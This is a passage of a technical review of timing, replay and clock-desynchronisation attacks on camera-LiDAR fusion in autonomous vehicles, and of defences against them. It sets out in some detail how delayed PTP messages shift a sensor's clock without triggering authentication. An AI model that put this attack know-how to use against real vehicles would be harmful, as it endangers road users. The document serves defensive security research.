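Identity switches rose almost eightfold with the three-frame camera delay, but they explain very little of the fall in MOTA. Wang and colleagues report 610 misses and 1,135 false alarms for the version with matching scores. Together with ten identity switches and a MOTA of 82.1, this implies about 9,800 true car boxes in the test data. A MOTA of 22.1 then means about 7,600 errors, of which only 78 are identity switches. Nearly all the errors are therefore cars that the tracker missed or boxes that matched no car, so the delay mostly reduced detection, even though MOTA is a tracking score.

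### Does tracking depend on the camera?

Shahriar and colleagues suggest that tracking relies more on the camera because tracking does not need exact three-dimensional boxes. They also suggest that the rich texture in images may help tell objects apart better than sparse LiDAR points do.

This explanation would suit a tracker that recognises a car by its appearance. *Joint Multi-Object Detection and Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Huang and Hao, 2021) presents one that links objects over time by comparing both their appearance and their motion. Wang and colleagues' system instead links cars by the overlap of their boxes and uses the image only to judge whether a car is present.

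The camera does improve tracking. When Wang and colleagues removed the image detector from a slightly improved version of their system, MOTA fell from 83.3 to 69.6. False alarms more than doubled, from 1,056 to 2,279, while misses rose only from 575 to 696. They attribute this to distant cars, which return very few LiDAR points but remain visible in the image.

Losing the camera therefore lowers the score by about 14 points, while images that are three frames late lower it by 60. If the scores are sound, a late image is much worse than none, and the cause is more likely false evidence from the old image than "reliance on the camera". The system projects a correctly placed LiDAR box into an old image, where the car may be somewhere else, and the image detector finds no car in the box. The resulting low confidence could lead the system to drop a real car.

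Low confidence also changes the order in which the system matches tracks to detections, but this effect is too small to explain the loss. When Wang and colleagues tested the worst case, matching the least confident tracks first, MOTA fell by only 8 points.

### Why equal delay looks harmless

If a car is moving at 10 m/s relative to the sensors and both of a tracker's inputs are half a second old, the tracker should place the car 5 m from its true position. The tracker has no information about the delay, so its predictions cannot correct for it. BEVFusion lost nearly 90 percent of its car mAP when both inputs were one frame late, yet MMF-JDT's scores hardly changed when both were five frames late.

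The likely reason is that the two tests used different reference frames. Shahriar and colleagues do not state which frame's true boxes they used for tracking, but the results practically rule out the current frame. HOTA averages over a range of overlap thresholds, including very strict ones, so even a modest shift in the boxes should lower the score noticeably, but it fell by only one point. The evaluation must have compared the delayed output with true boxes from about the same moment as the delayed data.

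If so, the 1.4 percent loss shows that the tracker works normally on delayed data when the images and scans match each other. The vehicle would still receive every car's position half a second late.

The results for a single late sensor are harder to explain. If the evaluation used true boxes from the moment of the scan, late scans would cause no position error, which fits the MOTA of 80.5. But the image in that test was five frames newer than the scan, and a box projected into an image half a second too new should miss its car about as often as one projected into an image half a second too old. The score with old images was 7.3. The late-scan score even exceeds the 69.6 that Wang and colleagues measured without an image detector, as if the mismatched images were still useful.

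If the true boxes came from the moment of the image, that would explain the collapse with late images very well, but not why late scans caused no similar collapse. With late images, the LiDAR boxes would be correct for the present but ahead of the reference, so each displaced box would count as both a false alarm and a miss. Late scans would put the LiDAR boxes behind the reference, which should have had a similar effect.

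The same imbalance appears across all combinations of constant delay. When the image is three frames older than the scan, MOTA is about 22, whether the scan is on time, one frame late or two frames late. When the scan is older than the image, by any amount up to five frames, MOTA drops by at most about two points. Some of this imbalance might come from a real difference between the sensors, or from how the test software numbered the frames. Scoring the same output against the true boxes of the current frame, the image's frame and the scan's frame would help tell these explanations apart.

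The evidence that tracking depends on the camera while detection depends on the LiDAR is still weak. The two results may differ because of how they were scored. They also come from different models, and Shahriar and colleagues tested only one tracker, on one dataset and one class of object. A useful second test would use a tracker that recognises cars by appearance, such as Huang and Hao's.

### What the random delays show

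Shahriar and colleagues attribute the 60.5 percent loss to frames arriving out of order. But each stream had its own random delays, so the sensors were also out of step with each other. Constant camera delays alone ruin the score, so this mismatch could account for most of the loss. Giving the image and the scan in each frame the same random delay would isolate the effect of order, because the two would always match but arrive in the wrong sequence.

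The tests that randomly delayed only one stream do not support the explanation either. In the example above, disorder in the scans should disrupt tracking most, because the positions come from the LiDAR. But when the scans were randomly delayed by up to four frames, MOTA was still 78.4, with only 15 identity switches.

When images were delayed at random by up to two frames, all five scores, including the 33 identity switches, were identical to those for a constant delay of one frame. Random delays should not produce exactly the same errors as a constant delay, so the software may have applied the random delays in a way that left the frames largely in order.

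Chance also affects these figures. A random camera delay of at most one frame changed nothing when the scans were on time, so the software probably rounded it down to zero. If it did, two of the tests were repeats, both with images on time and scans randomly late by up to five frames. Their MOTA scores were 67.6 and 80.6. With a 13-point difference between repeats, the 60.5 percent loss is only a rough estimate, unless it is an average over many runs.

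The mechanism in the numerical example is still sound. A tracker that actually received shuffled scans would have trouble following fast objects, but the KITTI results do not measure how much.

### A simulated car with replayed scans

In a recorded drive, the vehicle follows the same path whatever the software detects. To find out how perception errors affect driving, Shahriar and colleagues connected Autoware to AWSIM Lab, a driving simulator, and ran it on a map of Tokyo's Nishishinjuku district. Autoware controlled the simulated car, so its driving affected what the sensors recorded next.

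The attack was the replay described earlier, not a simple delay. The attacker imitated all three of the car's LiDARs, observed that each sent a scan every 100 ms, and published an older scan just before the next one was due. Autoware therefore received a mix of old and new scans.

In the worst case Shahriar and colleagues describe, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at an intersection and hit it head-on. In another scene, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. Braking like that on a real road could cause a rear-end collision.

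A phantom vehicle appears because the old scan contains real reflections from a vehicle that has since moved. A truck may be missed because the old scans date from before it came into view, or because it has appeared in too few scans for the tracker to confirm it.

Mixed scans can also make one car appear as two. If the car approaches at 10 m/s and the replayed scan is 500 ms old, the car appears alternately at its true position and 5 m further away. Shahriar and colleagues note that the tracker may then assign the two positions separate identity numbers and treat them as different vehicles. The planner would have to avoid both the real car and the false one.

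These scenes are demonstrations, and Shahriar and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, how often the attack caused a crash, or how often the car crashed without an attack. The simulation shows that replayed scans can lead to a collision in a complete driving system, but not how likely one is.

The simulation also did not test camera and LiDAR fusion, because Autoware used the car's single camera for traffic lights and detected other road users mainly from the LiDAR scans. The collision therefore came from old and contradictory LiDAR data and did not require a mismatch with the camera. This fits the detection results, in which the age of the scan usually did more damage than misalignment. The simulation is also another reason to doubt the suggestion from the KITTI tracking results that late scans are almost harmless.

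### Errors in the vehicle's own position

Old scans can also cause errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own position. A system for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) compares each scan with the map it has built so far and estimates the vehicle's position from the best fit. A scan that is 500 ms old fits best at the place where the vehicle was half a second ago. At 30 km/h, that is 4.2 m behind its true position. In a bend with a radius of 20 m, the estimated heading would also be wrong by about 12 degrees.

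When old and new scans alternate, the estimates conflict with each other and with the inertial sensors, which report steady forward motion. In the simulation, the estimated position drifted, the planner used it, and the car hit the curb. Shahriar and colleagues also mention cars that left their lane or hit objects beside the road. As with the truck, they give examples but no failure rate or average position error.

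This type of failure can occur without other traffic, and the position error grows with the vehicle's own speed. Correct detections do not solve the problem, because the planner still has to place the detected objects and the vehicle on the same map.

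## Why timing attacks are hard to defend against

Shahriar and colleagues and Finkenzeller and colleagues both consider timing attacks stealthier than spatial perturbations, which change what a sensor reports about the scene, for example by adding a false car to the point cloud. Put together, the case for calling timing attacks harder to defend against has four premises:

- The images and point clouds are genuine, so checks on their content find nothing wrong.
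- A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that it arrived promptly.
- Transit times in a network vary anyway, which hides small delays.
- Delay can also mislead the protocol that synchronises the clocks, so the timestamps may be wrong too.

All four hold in some circumstances, but not always together. For instance, most delays that network variation can hide are too short to do harm.

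### Checks built for false objects

Shahriar and colleagues explain why time-shifted data should pass three published defences against false sensor content, but they did not run any of the three on delayed data. PercepGuard compares an object's movement with its class label, so it might flag a "pedestrian" that moves like a car. Connecting the Dots learns which objects normally appear together and looks for scenes that break the pattern. PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors.

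| Defence | Why delayed data may pass | When the defence may still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | A car seen half a second late still moves like a car | Random delays make a car jump and reverse |
| Connecting the Dots | A street scene from half a second ago is an ordinary street scene | No obvious case |
| PhyScout | A small shift looks like ordinary sensor error | A large sideways shift separates the two sensors' boxes |

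The argument is most convincing for Connecting the Dots. For PercepGuard, its strength depends on the pattern of delay. A steady delay would mostly pass, but a random one might not. In the earlier example, random delay made a car seem to back away and then approach at 180 km/h, which no real car does.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that, for PhyScout, timestamp changes within the tolerance window create no obvious conflict between the sensors. But a false timestamp can hide an actual misalignment much larger than the window, and whether this misalignment creates a visible conflict depends on the direction of movement.

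Suppose a check projects the LiDAR's box into the image and requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the camera's box. A car drives straight at the vehicle at 10 m/s, and the scan is 200 ms old, so the LiDAR shows the car at 22 m instead of 20 m. Its box in the image is about 9 percent too small in width and height, so the IoU is about 0.83 and the check passes despite the 2 m error. If a 4 m long car crosses the road at the same speed, the old scan puts it 2 m to one side, the IoU drops to 0.33, and the check fails.

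CLOCs lost nearly all its detections when one sensor was delayed by 200 ms, apparently because the camera and LiDAR data no longer matched. A cross-sensor check should be able to detect a mismatch that large, but it can't detect a delay that affects both sensors equally.

Finkenzeller and colleagues propose consistency checks but did not test them. They start from a published method that computes several depth maps from camera and LiDAR data and looks for differences between them. They would extend it to all the vehicle's sensors, compare quantities such as vehicle speed, and trust a sensor only if it agrees with the majority. If one camera and one LiDAR disagree, there is no majority, so the check needs a third source. Comparing speeds is also a weak test for a steady delay, because an old scan still gives the correct speed when the vehicle's speed is constant. If the vehicle brakes at 5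 m/s², a scan that is 200 ms old implies a speed only 1 m/s too high.

### Spoofing that passes the same checks

Timing attacks may not be the only attacks that pass content checks. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes a spoofing attack that is also designed to pass them. An attacker beside the road or on an overpass uses two devices. One projects an infrared pattern that produces a false object in the camera image, and the other injects matching points into the LiDAR's data. If the injected points line up with the false object in the image, the data from the two sensors match even though the object does not exist.

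Khan and Hasan pasted image patches and point clusters into 400 KITTI scenes instead of building the devices. They added a false car to 200 scenes and a false pedestrian to the other 200, each 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector reported 342 of the 400 false objects (85.5 percent) as real. These were 176 cars, with a mean confidence of 0.75, and 166 pedestrians, with a mean confidence of 0.56.

These figures are weaker evidence about sensor fusion than they appear. Khan and Hasan describe the target as an early-fusion pipeline, but its detector is PointPillars, which was designed for point clouds alone. The results also do not show that the false image patch contributed anything to the attack, because Khan and Hasan report no runs with only the patch or only the false points. They did not test any defences.

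Coordinated spoofing should nevertheless pass a check like PhyScout, because it is designed to make the sensors agree. As with delayed data, this argument is plausible but untested.

### What a signature proves

A sender can use a secret key to compute a message authentication code from a scan's content and attach it to the scan. The code no longer matches if anyone changes the point cloud or the timestamp, but it still matches if someone only holds the message for 100 ms. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) points out that a delayed copy of a time signal has the same cryptographic properties as the original.

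The receiver could compare the signed timestamp with its own clock, but this works only if the two clocks agree, and messages sent over the same network usually keep them synchronised. *Security Requirements of Time Protocols in Packet Switched Networks* (Mizrahi, 2014), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, analyses ten kinds of attack on such messages. Six of them can give a clock a false time. The table shows who can carry them out when the protocol has cryptographic protection.

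| Attack that gives a clock false time | Attacker with keys or inside access | Attacker without keys |
|---|---|---|
| Altering messages | yes | no |
| Impersonating another clock | yes | no |
| Replaying old messages | yes | no |
| Becoming the time source | yes | no |
| Delaying messages | yes | yes |
| Deceiving the time source, for example with false GPS signals | yes | yes |

Authentication stops an outsider from carrying out four of the six attacks. False GPS signals matter less for camera and LiDAR fusion because they shift all the vehicle's clocks together, so delay is the main remaining threat.

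Encryption does not prevent delay attacks on clock synchronisation. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) shows that the length, timing and direction of encrypted packets are enough to identify Precision Time Protocol (PTP) traffic, and even the type of each message, with very high probability. An attacker can therefore pick out the synchronisation messages and delay only those.

Authentication would still have helped against the clock attack in the DejaVu laboratory. PTP devices announce the quality of their clocks, and the Best Master Clock Algorithm chooses the best one as grandmaster. The hostile computer became grandmaster by announcing a better clock than the others. Mizrahi requires devices to authenticate these announcements and to check that the sender is authorised to be a time source. A car maker knows every device in the vehicle, so the list of authorised sources could be very short.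 An attacker would then have to take over the genuine grandmaster or delay timing messages instead.

Cryptography also gives the receiver more work, because it has to verify messages. Mizrahi describes attackers who overload the verifier with floods of fake messages, which they can send without any keys.

### What arrival times reveal

The fusion computer can record when each message arrives by its own clock and subtract the timestamp. Call the result the apparent age. If the fusion computer's clock is right,

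apparent age = true age on arrival − timestamp error,

where the error is positive if the timestamp is later than the capture time. Suppose a scan normally takes 2 ms to arrive.

| Case | True age on arrival | Timestamp error | Apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scan | 2 ms | 0 | 2 ms |
| Scan held for 100 ms | 102 ms | 0 | 102 ms |
| LiDAR clock 100 ms behind | 2 ms | −100 ms | 102 ms |
| LiDAR clock 100 ms ahead | 2 ms | +100 ms | −98 ms |
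| Scan held for 100 ms, timestamp 100 ms too late | 102 ms | +100 ms | 2 ms |

A timing attack looks normal only if the attacker delays the scan and falsifies its timestamp by the same amount. An attacker who controls the LiDAR's ECU can do this easily by holding each scan for 100 ms, then stamping it with the current time and signing it. An attacker who controls only a network switch must delay the scans and also move the LiDAR's clock forward.

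The synchroniser does not perform this check, but it is simple to add. Finkenzeller and colleagues write that timestamps expose a plain delay, so their claim that delays are hard to detect applies mainly to systems without timestamps.

Variation in transit times makes the check less precise. If normal transit takes between 1 and 6 ms, the alarm threshold has to be at least 6 ms, and an attacker can add up to 5 ms to the fastest messages without triggering it. By the earlier calculation, moving a car out of its box at 10 m/s takes a much longer delay, about 70 ms. Normal variation could hide a delay that long only on a network so congested that the vehicle would have a timing problem even without an attacker.

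Sequence numbers expose replay, a cruder attack than delay. If the sender numbers its messages and the authentication code covers the number, a replayed scan has a number that the fusion computer has already seen, and the attacker cannot change it without the key. This check misses a steady delay because the numbers stay in order and, as Mizrahi points out, a delayed packet still arrives exactly once.

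### How a delay misleads a clock

In a two-way time exchange, the grandmaster sends a message at time *T*<sub>1</sub> by its own clock, and the sensor receives it at *T*<sub>2</sub> by the sensor's clock. The sensor replies at *T*<sub>3</sub>, and the grandmaster receives the reply at *T*<sub>4</sub>. Let *θ* be the amount by which the sensor's clock is ahead, *p* the delay on the way out and *q* the delay on the way back. Then

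*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub> = *p* + *θ*

*T*<sub>4</sub> − *T*<sub>3</sub> = *q* − *θ*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives

[(*T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>) − (*T*<sub>4</sub> − *T*<sub>3</sub>)] / 2 = *θ* + (*p* − *q*)/2.

The clock synchronization protocol calculates the clock offset by assuming that messages take equally long in both directions. If an attacker adds a delay *d* in one direction, the calculated offset is wrong by *d*/2, even though all four clock readings are unaltered and every message can carry a valid authentication code.

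Suppose the LiDAR's clock is correct and a message normally takes 0.1 ms in each direction. An attacker then starts delaying every reply by 200 ms. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| | First exchange | Later exchange |
|---|---|---|
| True offset of the LiDAR's clock | 0 | +100 |
| *T*<sub>1</sub> | 0.0 | 1000.0 |
| *T*<sub>2</sub> | 0.1 | 1100.1 |
| *T*<sub>3</sub> | 10.0 | 1110.0 |
| *T*<sub>4</sub> | 210.1 | 1210.1 |
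| Calculated offset | −100 | 0 |
| Calculated one-way delay | 100.1 | 100.1 |

After the first exchange, the LiDAR's ECU calculates that its clock is 100 ms slow and moves it forward. From then on the calculated offset is zero, so the protocol reports that the clock is synchronised when it is 100 ms fast. If the attacker also delays each scan by 100 ms, the scan's apparent age is normal and the synchroniser pairs it with an image captured 100 ms later.

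The attack leaves a trace, because it raises the calculated one-way delay from 0.1 ms to 100.1 ms, far too long for a few metres of cable. No message can arrive before it is sent, so *p* and *q* cannot be negative. The true offset *θ* must therefore lie between −(*T*<sub>4</sub> − *T*<sub>3</sub>) and *T*<sub>2</sub> − *T*<sub>1</sub>, which is between −200.1 and 0.1 ms in the first exchange. The calculated offset is the midpoint of this range, so its error is at most half the round-trip time, excluding the sensor's pause before it replies.

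*Encryption is Futile* criticises earlier research for overlooking guaranteed bounds on clock error, and concludes that synchronisation over a network can be highly precise or secure against delay, but not both. This trade-off is less serious for sensor fusion. If the ECU rejects every exchange with a round trip longer than 2 ms, an attacker can shift the ECU's clock by at most 1 ms, which misplaces a car moving at 10 m/s by 1 cm. The same limit does not give comparable protection to an application that needs microsecond precision.

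Vehicles use a version of PTP called gPTP. On Ethernet links, it measures the delay between neighbouring devices in a separate exchange and then applies it to the one-way messages that distribute the time. The software company Tweede golf points out in *Authentication for PTP* that an attacker can delay only the time messages without affecting any measured delay. Delaying them by *d* causes an error of the full *d* instead of *d*/2, and a limit on the measured link delay does not catch it. Tweede golf calls PTP's current security mechanism "critically broken" because it protects individual messages but not the time they convey.

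### Protecting clocks and timestamps

Narula and Humphreys prove that one-way synchronisation can never be secure against delay, because the receiver cannot distinguish a late message from an error in its own clock. For two-way synchronisation they derive three conditions, relative to an alert limit, the largest clock error the system will accept without raising an alarm:

- Both sides send signals that an attacker cannot predict, for instance because they carry authentication codes. Otherwise the attacker can forge a message and send it early.
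- No route is faster than the normal one by more than the alert limit. An attacker with a faster route could deliver one message early and the reply late, which leaves the round trip unchanged.
- The time source knows how long the round trip should take, and can measure it, to within the alert limit.

PTP is insecure by this standard because it learns the delay from the same messages that the attacker can hold back. An earlier proposal was to measure the delays when the system starts and watch for changes afterwards. Narula and Humphreys find this sufficient, though stricter than necessary. The approach suits a vehicle fairly well, since the cables never change length and an alert limit of a millisecond would be enough for fusion. But they warn that an attacker who takes over a device that relays the time is more powerful than one who interferes by radio, because the device can block the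 genuine signal completely.

*PTPsec* (2024), from the same research group as the desynchronisation study by Finkenzeller and colleagues, detects a difference in delay between the two directions without knowing the normal delay in advance. It requires a second network path with equal delay in both directions. In the example above, suppose a second path takes 0.2 ms each way. A message that goes out by the attacked path and returns by the second path takes 0.3 ms, while one that goes out by the second path and returns by the attacked path takes 200.3 ms. The grandmaster can time both round trips with its own clock, and the difference is the 200 ms that the attacker added.

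In its experiments, *PTPsec* detected constant and gradually increasing delays with microsecond accuracy. The paper describes the protocol as fully resilient against all known attacks on PTP. This is consistent with the limit in *Encryption is Futile* because *PTPsec* adds the assumption that the attacker has not also made the second path asymmetric. A LiDAR connected by a single cable has no second path, so its maker would have to add one.

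Another approach is to use several time sources. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *MS-PTP*, address insiders who hold valid keys and send false time. With *n* sources, *MS-PTP* tolerates *f* hostile ones if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1,

so protection against one hostile source requires four sources. The group proved a bound on the remaining clock error and built a prototype. Its project page, *Protecting Network Timing from Byzantine Attacks within Time-Sensitive IoT Networks*, reports successful tests against constant, random and cumulative delays, and describes the method as compatible with the existing PTP standard.

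Extra time sources help only if their messages take separate routes. If all the messages reach the LiDAR through the same compromised switch, the attacker can delay them equally, and they will agree on the wrong time. Narula and Humphreys raise a similar objection to an older scheme that compares several time sources with each other, because the attacker may delay only the messages to the receivers and leave the sources in agreement.

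A sensor's own free-running clock can also limit an attack. If it drifts by at most 50 parts per million, or 3 ms a minute, a sudden jump of 100 ms in network time is obvious. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to shift the time by no more than 50 microseconds per second, so a 100 ms error would take more than half an hour to build up. Shahriar and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check, combining PTP, satellite time and local clocks.

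Shahriar and colleagues also recommend timestamps that the hardware produces and signs. If the sensor chip signs the point cloud together with its capture time, a compromised program on the ECU cannot put a new timestamp on an old scan. This would address the hardest case in the table of apparent ages, at least for attackers who control only the software. It would not protect the hardware's clock, which still needs a trustworthy source of time. They acknowledge that these measures add overhead, and they did not build or test them.

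### Are timing attacks harder to stop?

Timing attacks are easier to prevent than spoofing attacks in one respect, because they normally require access to the vehicle's network. A manufacturer can restrict that access with authentication, lists of authorised devices and better-protected external connections. The spoofing attacker that Khan and Hasan describe needs only a clear view of the vehicle, and a manufacturer cannot close off a camera or LiDAR in the same way because both have to accept light from outside.

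Delaying scans with a program inside the vehicle avoids several difficulties of spoofing. Khan and Hasan note that a spoofer's two false signals have to reach the vehicle within the same fusion cycle, typically tens of milliseconds. The spoofer also has to estimate how the camera and LiDAR are mounted relative to each other, and keep adjusting the projection as the vehicle moves. Bright sunlight can weaken the infrared pattern.

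The claim that timing attacks are harder to defend against is strongest when the attacker controls the sensor's ECU, can sign messages with its key, and delays each scan by at most a few frames. Each scan then contains genuine data, carries a valid signature and appears to be a normal age. Better clock synchronisation would not help, because the ECU's clock is already correct and the attacker falsifies the timestamp. Defenders would have to rely on signed hardware timestamps or look for the delay in the sensor data. But authentication would not stop the same attacker from erasing a car from the point cloud either.

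The claim that timing attacks are hard to defend against is much weaker when the attacker is elsewhere on the network. The vehicle can detect a delay long enough to matter from arrival times unless the attacker also shifts a clock, and it can detect a clock shift of that size if it measures round-trip times. These defences have been proposed and partly prototyped. It is unclear how many production vehicles use them, and the default settings of ROS 2 and gPTP give little reason to expect that many do.

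Shahriar et al. and Finkenzeller et al. tested only timing attacks, and Khan and Hasan tested only spoofing, so none of them compared the two kinds of attack against the same detector and defences. A fair comparison would give both attackers equal access, match the attacks by the harm they cause, and measure how many of each the defences detect at the same false-alarm rate. Running PercepGuard and PhyScout on KITTI drives with delayed sensor data would be a modest start, and would replace the current arguments about those two defences with measurements.

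## Detecting misalignment from the sensor data

An attacker who controls a sensor's ECU can give late data a valid signature and a timestamp that makes its age appear normal, but the data still shows an older scene. If a cyclist has reached the kerb in the camera image but is 2 m short of it in the point cloud, the two sensors recorded different moments, even if their timestamps match.

Shahriar and colleagues built a detector called AION on this idea and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. AION runs alongside the fusion model and computes a misalignment score from the most recent images and scans, without using their timestamps. If the score exceeds a threshold, AION raises an alarm and leaves the handling of the suspect data to the vehicle.

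### One encoder for two sensors

Software cannot directly compare a grid of pixels with a list of points, so AION converts each image and each scan into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. It starts with features extracted by other networks, which on KITTI were ResNet-50 for images and PointPillars for point clouds. On nuScenes, AION used the features that BEVFusion computes for its own detections. An encoder shared by both sensors then turns the features into embeddings.

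The similarity *S*<sub>ij</sub> between image *i* and scan *j* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

*L* = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*S*<sub>ii</sub> − 1)² + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *λ*<sub>ij</sub> max(0, *S*<sub>ij</sub>)²,

where *λ*<sub>ij</sub> = tanh(|*i* − *j*|/*τ*).

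The first sum pushes the similarity of matching pairs towards 1. The second penalises similarity between an image and a scan from different moments, and the weight *λ* sets how heavily. (Here *τ* is a scaling factor, unrelated to the tolerance window.) With *τ* = 2, the weight is 0.46 for frames one step apart, 0.76 for two steps and 0.99 for five. A similarity of 0.6 therefore adds 0.17 to the loss for frames one step apart and 0.36 for frames five steps apart.

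Ordinary contrastive training treats every pair as either a match or a mismatch. That suits unrelated photographs, but two frames taken 100 ms apart show almost the same street, and an encoder trained to treat them as a mismatch would learn to rely on accidental details. The graded weight avoids this problem, but it also trains the encoder less strongly to separate neighbouring frames. This is a drawback because a delay of one frame is enough to ruin the accuracy of some object detectors.

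### The best path through the matrix

While running, AION keeps the embeddings of a few recent images and scans and calculates the similarity of every image to every scan. The tests used three of each, which gave a 3 by 3 matrix. If the sensors are aligned, the highest values lie on the diagonal, where image 1 is paired with scan 1, image 2 with scan 2 and so on.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a standard method for matching two sequences that run at different speeds. It finds a path through the matrix from the top left cell to the bottom right cell, and each step moves one cell right, down, or diagonally down and right. AION uses the path with the largest sum of similarities, which it finds by filling in a second table, *R*, from the top left. Each entry in *R* is the similarity in the corresponding cell of the matrix plus the largest of three neighbouring entries in *R*, which are the ones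 above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left.

The last cell contains the reward for the best path. With *w* images and *w* scans, perfect alignment should give a reward of *w*, so the anomaly score is *w* minus the reward.

Take three consecutive frames and suppose that an image and a scan have a similarity of 1 if they show the same moment and 0 otherwise. If the sensors are aligned, the matrix is:

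| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best path follows the diagonal. Its reward is 3 and the anomaly score is 0.

If the camera runs one frame late, the second image shows the moment of scan 1, the third shows the moment of scan 2, and the first shows a moment before any scan. The table gives each similarity, with the accumulated reward *R* in brackets.

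| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Image 2 | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
| Image 3 | 0 (1) | 1 (2) | 0 (2) |

The best path goes down to image 2, diagonally to the cell for image 3 and scan 2, and then right to the last cell. It includes only two matches, so the anomaly score rises to 1. The path also runs below the diagonal, which shows that the images are older than the scans.

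AION samples frames at growing intervals, apparently 2, 4 and 8 frames back, so that three samples cover more time than consecutive frames would. With this spacing, a one-frame camera delay lowers the values on the diagonal but rarely produces an exact match elsewhere in the matrix. Shahriar and colleagues also tried longer windows, and detection was best with three or five samples and generally declined from seven upwards.

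### Results with one sensor attacked

The usual measure for such a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of attacked windows that the detector catches against the share of normal windows that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

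Suppose three attacked windows score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three normal ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked window scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attacked and a normal window, so the AUROC is 0.89. But a threshold that avoids all false alarms must be above 0.5, so it detects at most two of the three attacks.

Shahriar and colleagues tested AION on KITTI and nuScenes with the seven delay patterns described earlier, where "constant" means a frozen frame. They counted a window as attacked if at least half of its image-scan pairs contained a delayed sample. The table gives the AUROC for each pattern.

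| Pattern | KITTI: camera | KITTI: LiDAR | KITTI: both | nuScenes: camera | nuScenes: LiDAR | nuScenes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | 0.9717 | 0.9690 | 0.1274 | 0.9791 | 0.9781 | 0.0983 |
| Random | 0.9214 | 0.9531 | 0.9092 | 0.9572 | 0.9577 | 0.9394 |
| Drift | 0.9425 | 0.9356 | 0.9331 | 0.9463 | 0.9497 | 0.9433 |
| Jitter | 0.9583 | 0.9616 | 0.9149 | 0.9283 | 0.9280 | 0.9060 |
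| Reversal | 0.9398 | 0.9425 | 0.5218 | 0.9554 | 0.9552 | 0.5095 |
| Burst | 0.9255 | 0.9352 | 0.8720 | 0.9541 | 0.9505 | 0.9365 |
| Scheduler | 0.9611 | 0.9244 | 0.9034 | 0.9494 | 0.9518 | 0.9369 |

When one sensor is attacked, the average score is 0.9493 for the camera and 0.9495 for the LiDAR. Scores vary little between patterns, datasets and sensors. This is a good sign for the method, since the two versions of AION use different feature networks.

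AION also did better than two simpler detectors. One measured how irregular the intervals between timestamps were, and its AUROC was often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. The other averaged the correlation between matching camera and LiDAR features without looking for a path, and it did better than the first but worse than AION. Shahriar and colleagues did not compare AION with a check of arrival times against timestamps, which would be a stronger competitor when the attacker cannot falsify both.

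The extra computation is small. On an older graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, the shared encoder took 1.74 ms and the DTW step 1.52 ms, a total of 3.26 ms per inference. A perception system that runs at 10 to 20 Hz has 50 to 100 ms per frame. The 3.26 ms excludes the networks that extract the features, which add no computation if the fusion model already runs them, as BEVFusion does. A vehicle with a different fusion model would need either a new encoder trained on that model's features or additional networks.

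AION's tests leave out the simplest attack, a fixed offset, which caused the largest detection losses in the DejaVu experiments. The delays in AION's tests freeze, grow, fluctuate or run backwards, and most exceed one frame for part of the attack. On nuScenes, one frame may again mean half a second. If so, the good scores there are little evidence that AION can detect delays of 100 ms.

The group also ran AION on its laboratory network during the clock attack. The anomaly score rose with the misalignment and fell after the attack ended. The published result is a single plot with no detection rate, but it confirms that the detector works on pairs from a real synchroniser.

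### What a false-alarm rate of one percent means

A detector that checks ten windows a second and wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal ones raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. Consecutive windows overlap heavily, so the alarms will tend to cluster, but even a few dozen clusters an hour would be too many if each one made the car brake. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.003 percent of normal windows.

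An appendix to the AION paper reports the share of attacked windows the detector catches when the threshold keeps false alarms below 1 percent. With one sensor attacked, the share ranges from 3 percent (burst delays of the KITTI camera) to 71 percent (scheduler delays of the same camera). The average over the seven patterns is 44 percent for the camera and 49 percent for the LiDAR on KITTI, and 36 percent for each sensor on nuScenes.

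These rates are compatible with an AUROC near 0.95, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no vehicle could use. If AION catches 40 percent of the attacked windows in an hour-long drive with one ten-second attack, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 360 false ones, so nine in ten alarms are false.

Shahriar and colleagues call these results preliminary and explain that some windows within an attack are only slightly misaligned. An attack spans many windows, and one alarm may be enough to reveal it. If eight windows each had an independent 40 percent chance of detection, at least one would raise an alarm 98 percent of the time. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real figure is lower, and each window is also another chance for a false alarm. The paper does not report how many complete attacks AION detected or how quickly. Those figures would be more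 useful to a vehicle maker than the rate per window.

An appendix figure for KITTI with both sensors reversed conflicts with the main results. It gives a detection rate of 100 percent with false alarms below 1 percent, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the published AUROC is 0.5218. On nuScenes, the detection rate for the same attack is below 1 percent. Either the KITTI figure is an error or the two sets of results come from different versions of the score.

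Different versions are plausible because the appendix describes an extra step in which AION scales each matrix to values from 0 to 1. This is meant to let one threshold work for all scenes, since some produce lower similarities than others even when the sensors are aligned. But scaling keeps only the relative sizes of the values. If a steady one-frame delay lowers the whole diagonal but leaves it higher than the other cells, scaling raises it again and removes most of the evidence of the delay.

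### When both sensors are equally late

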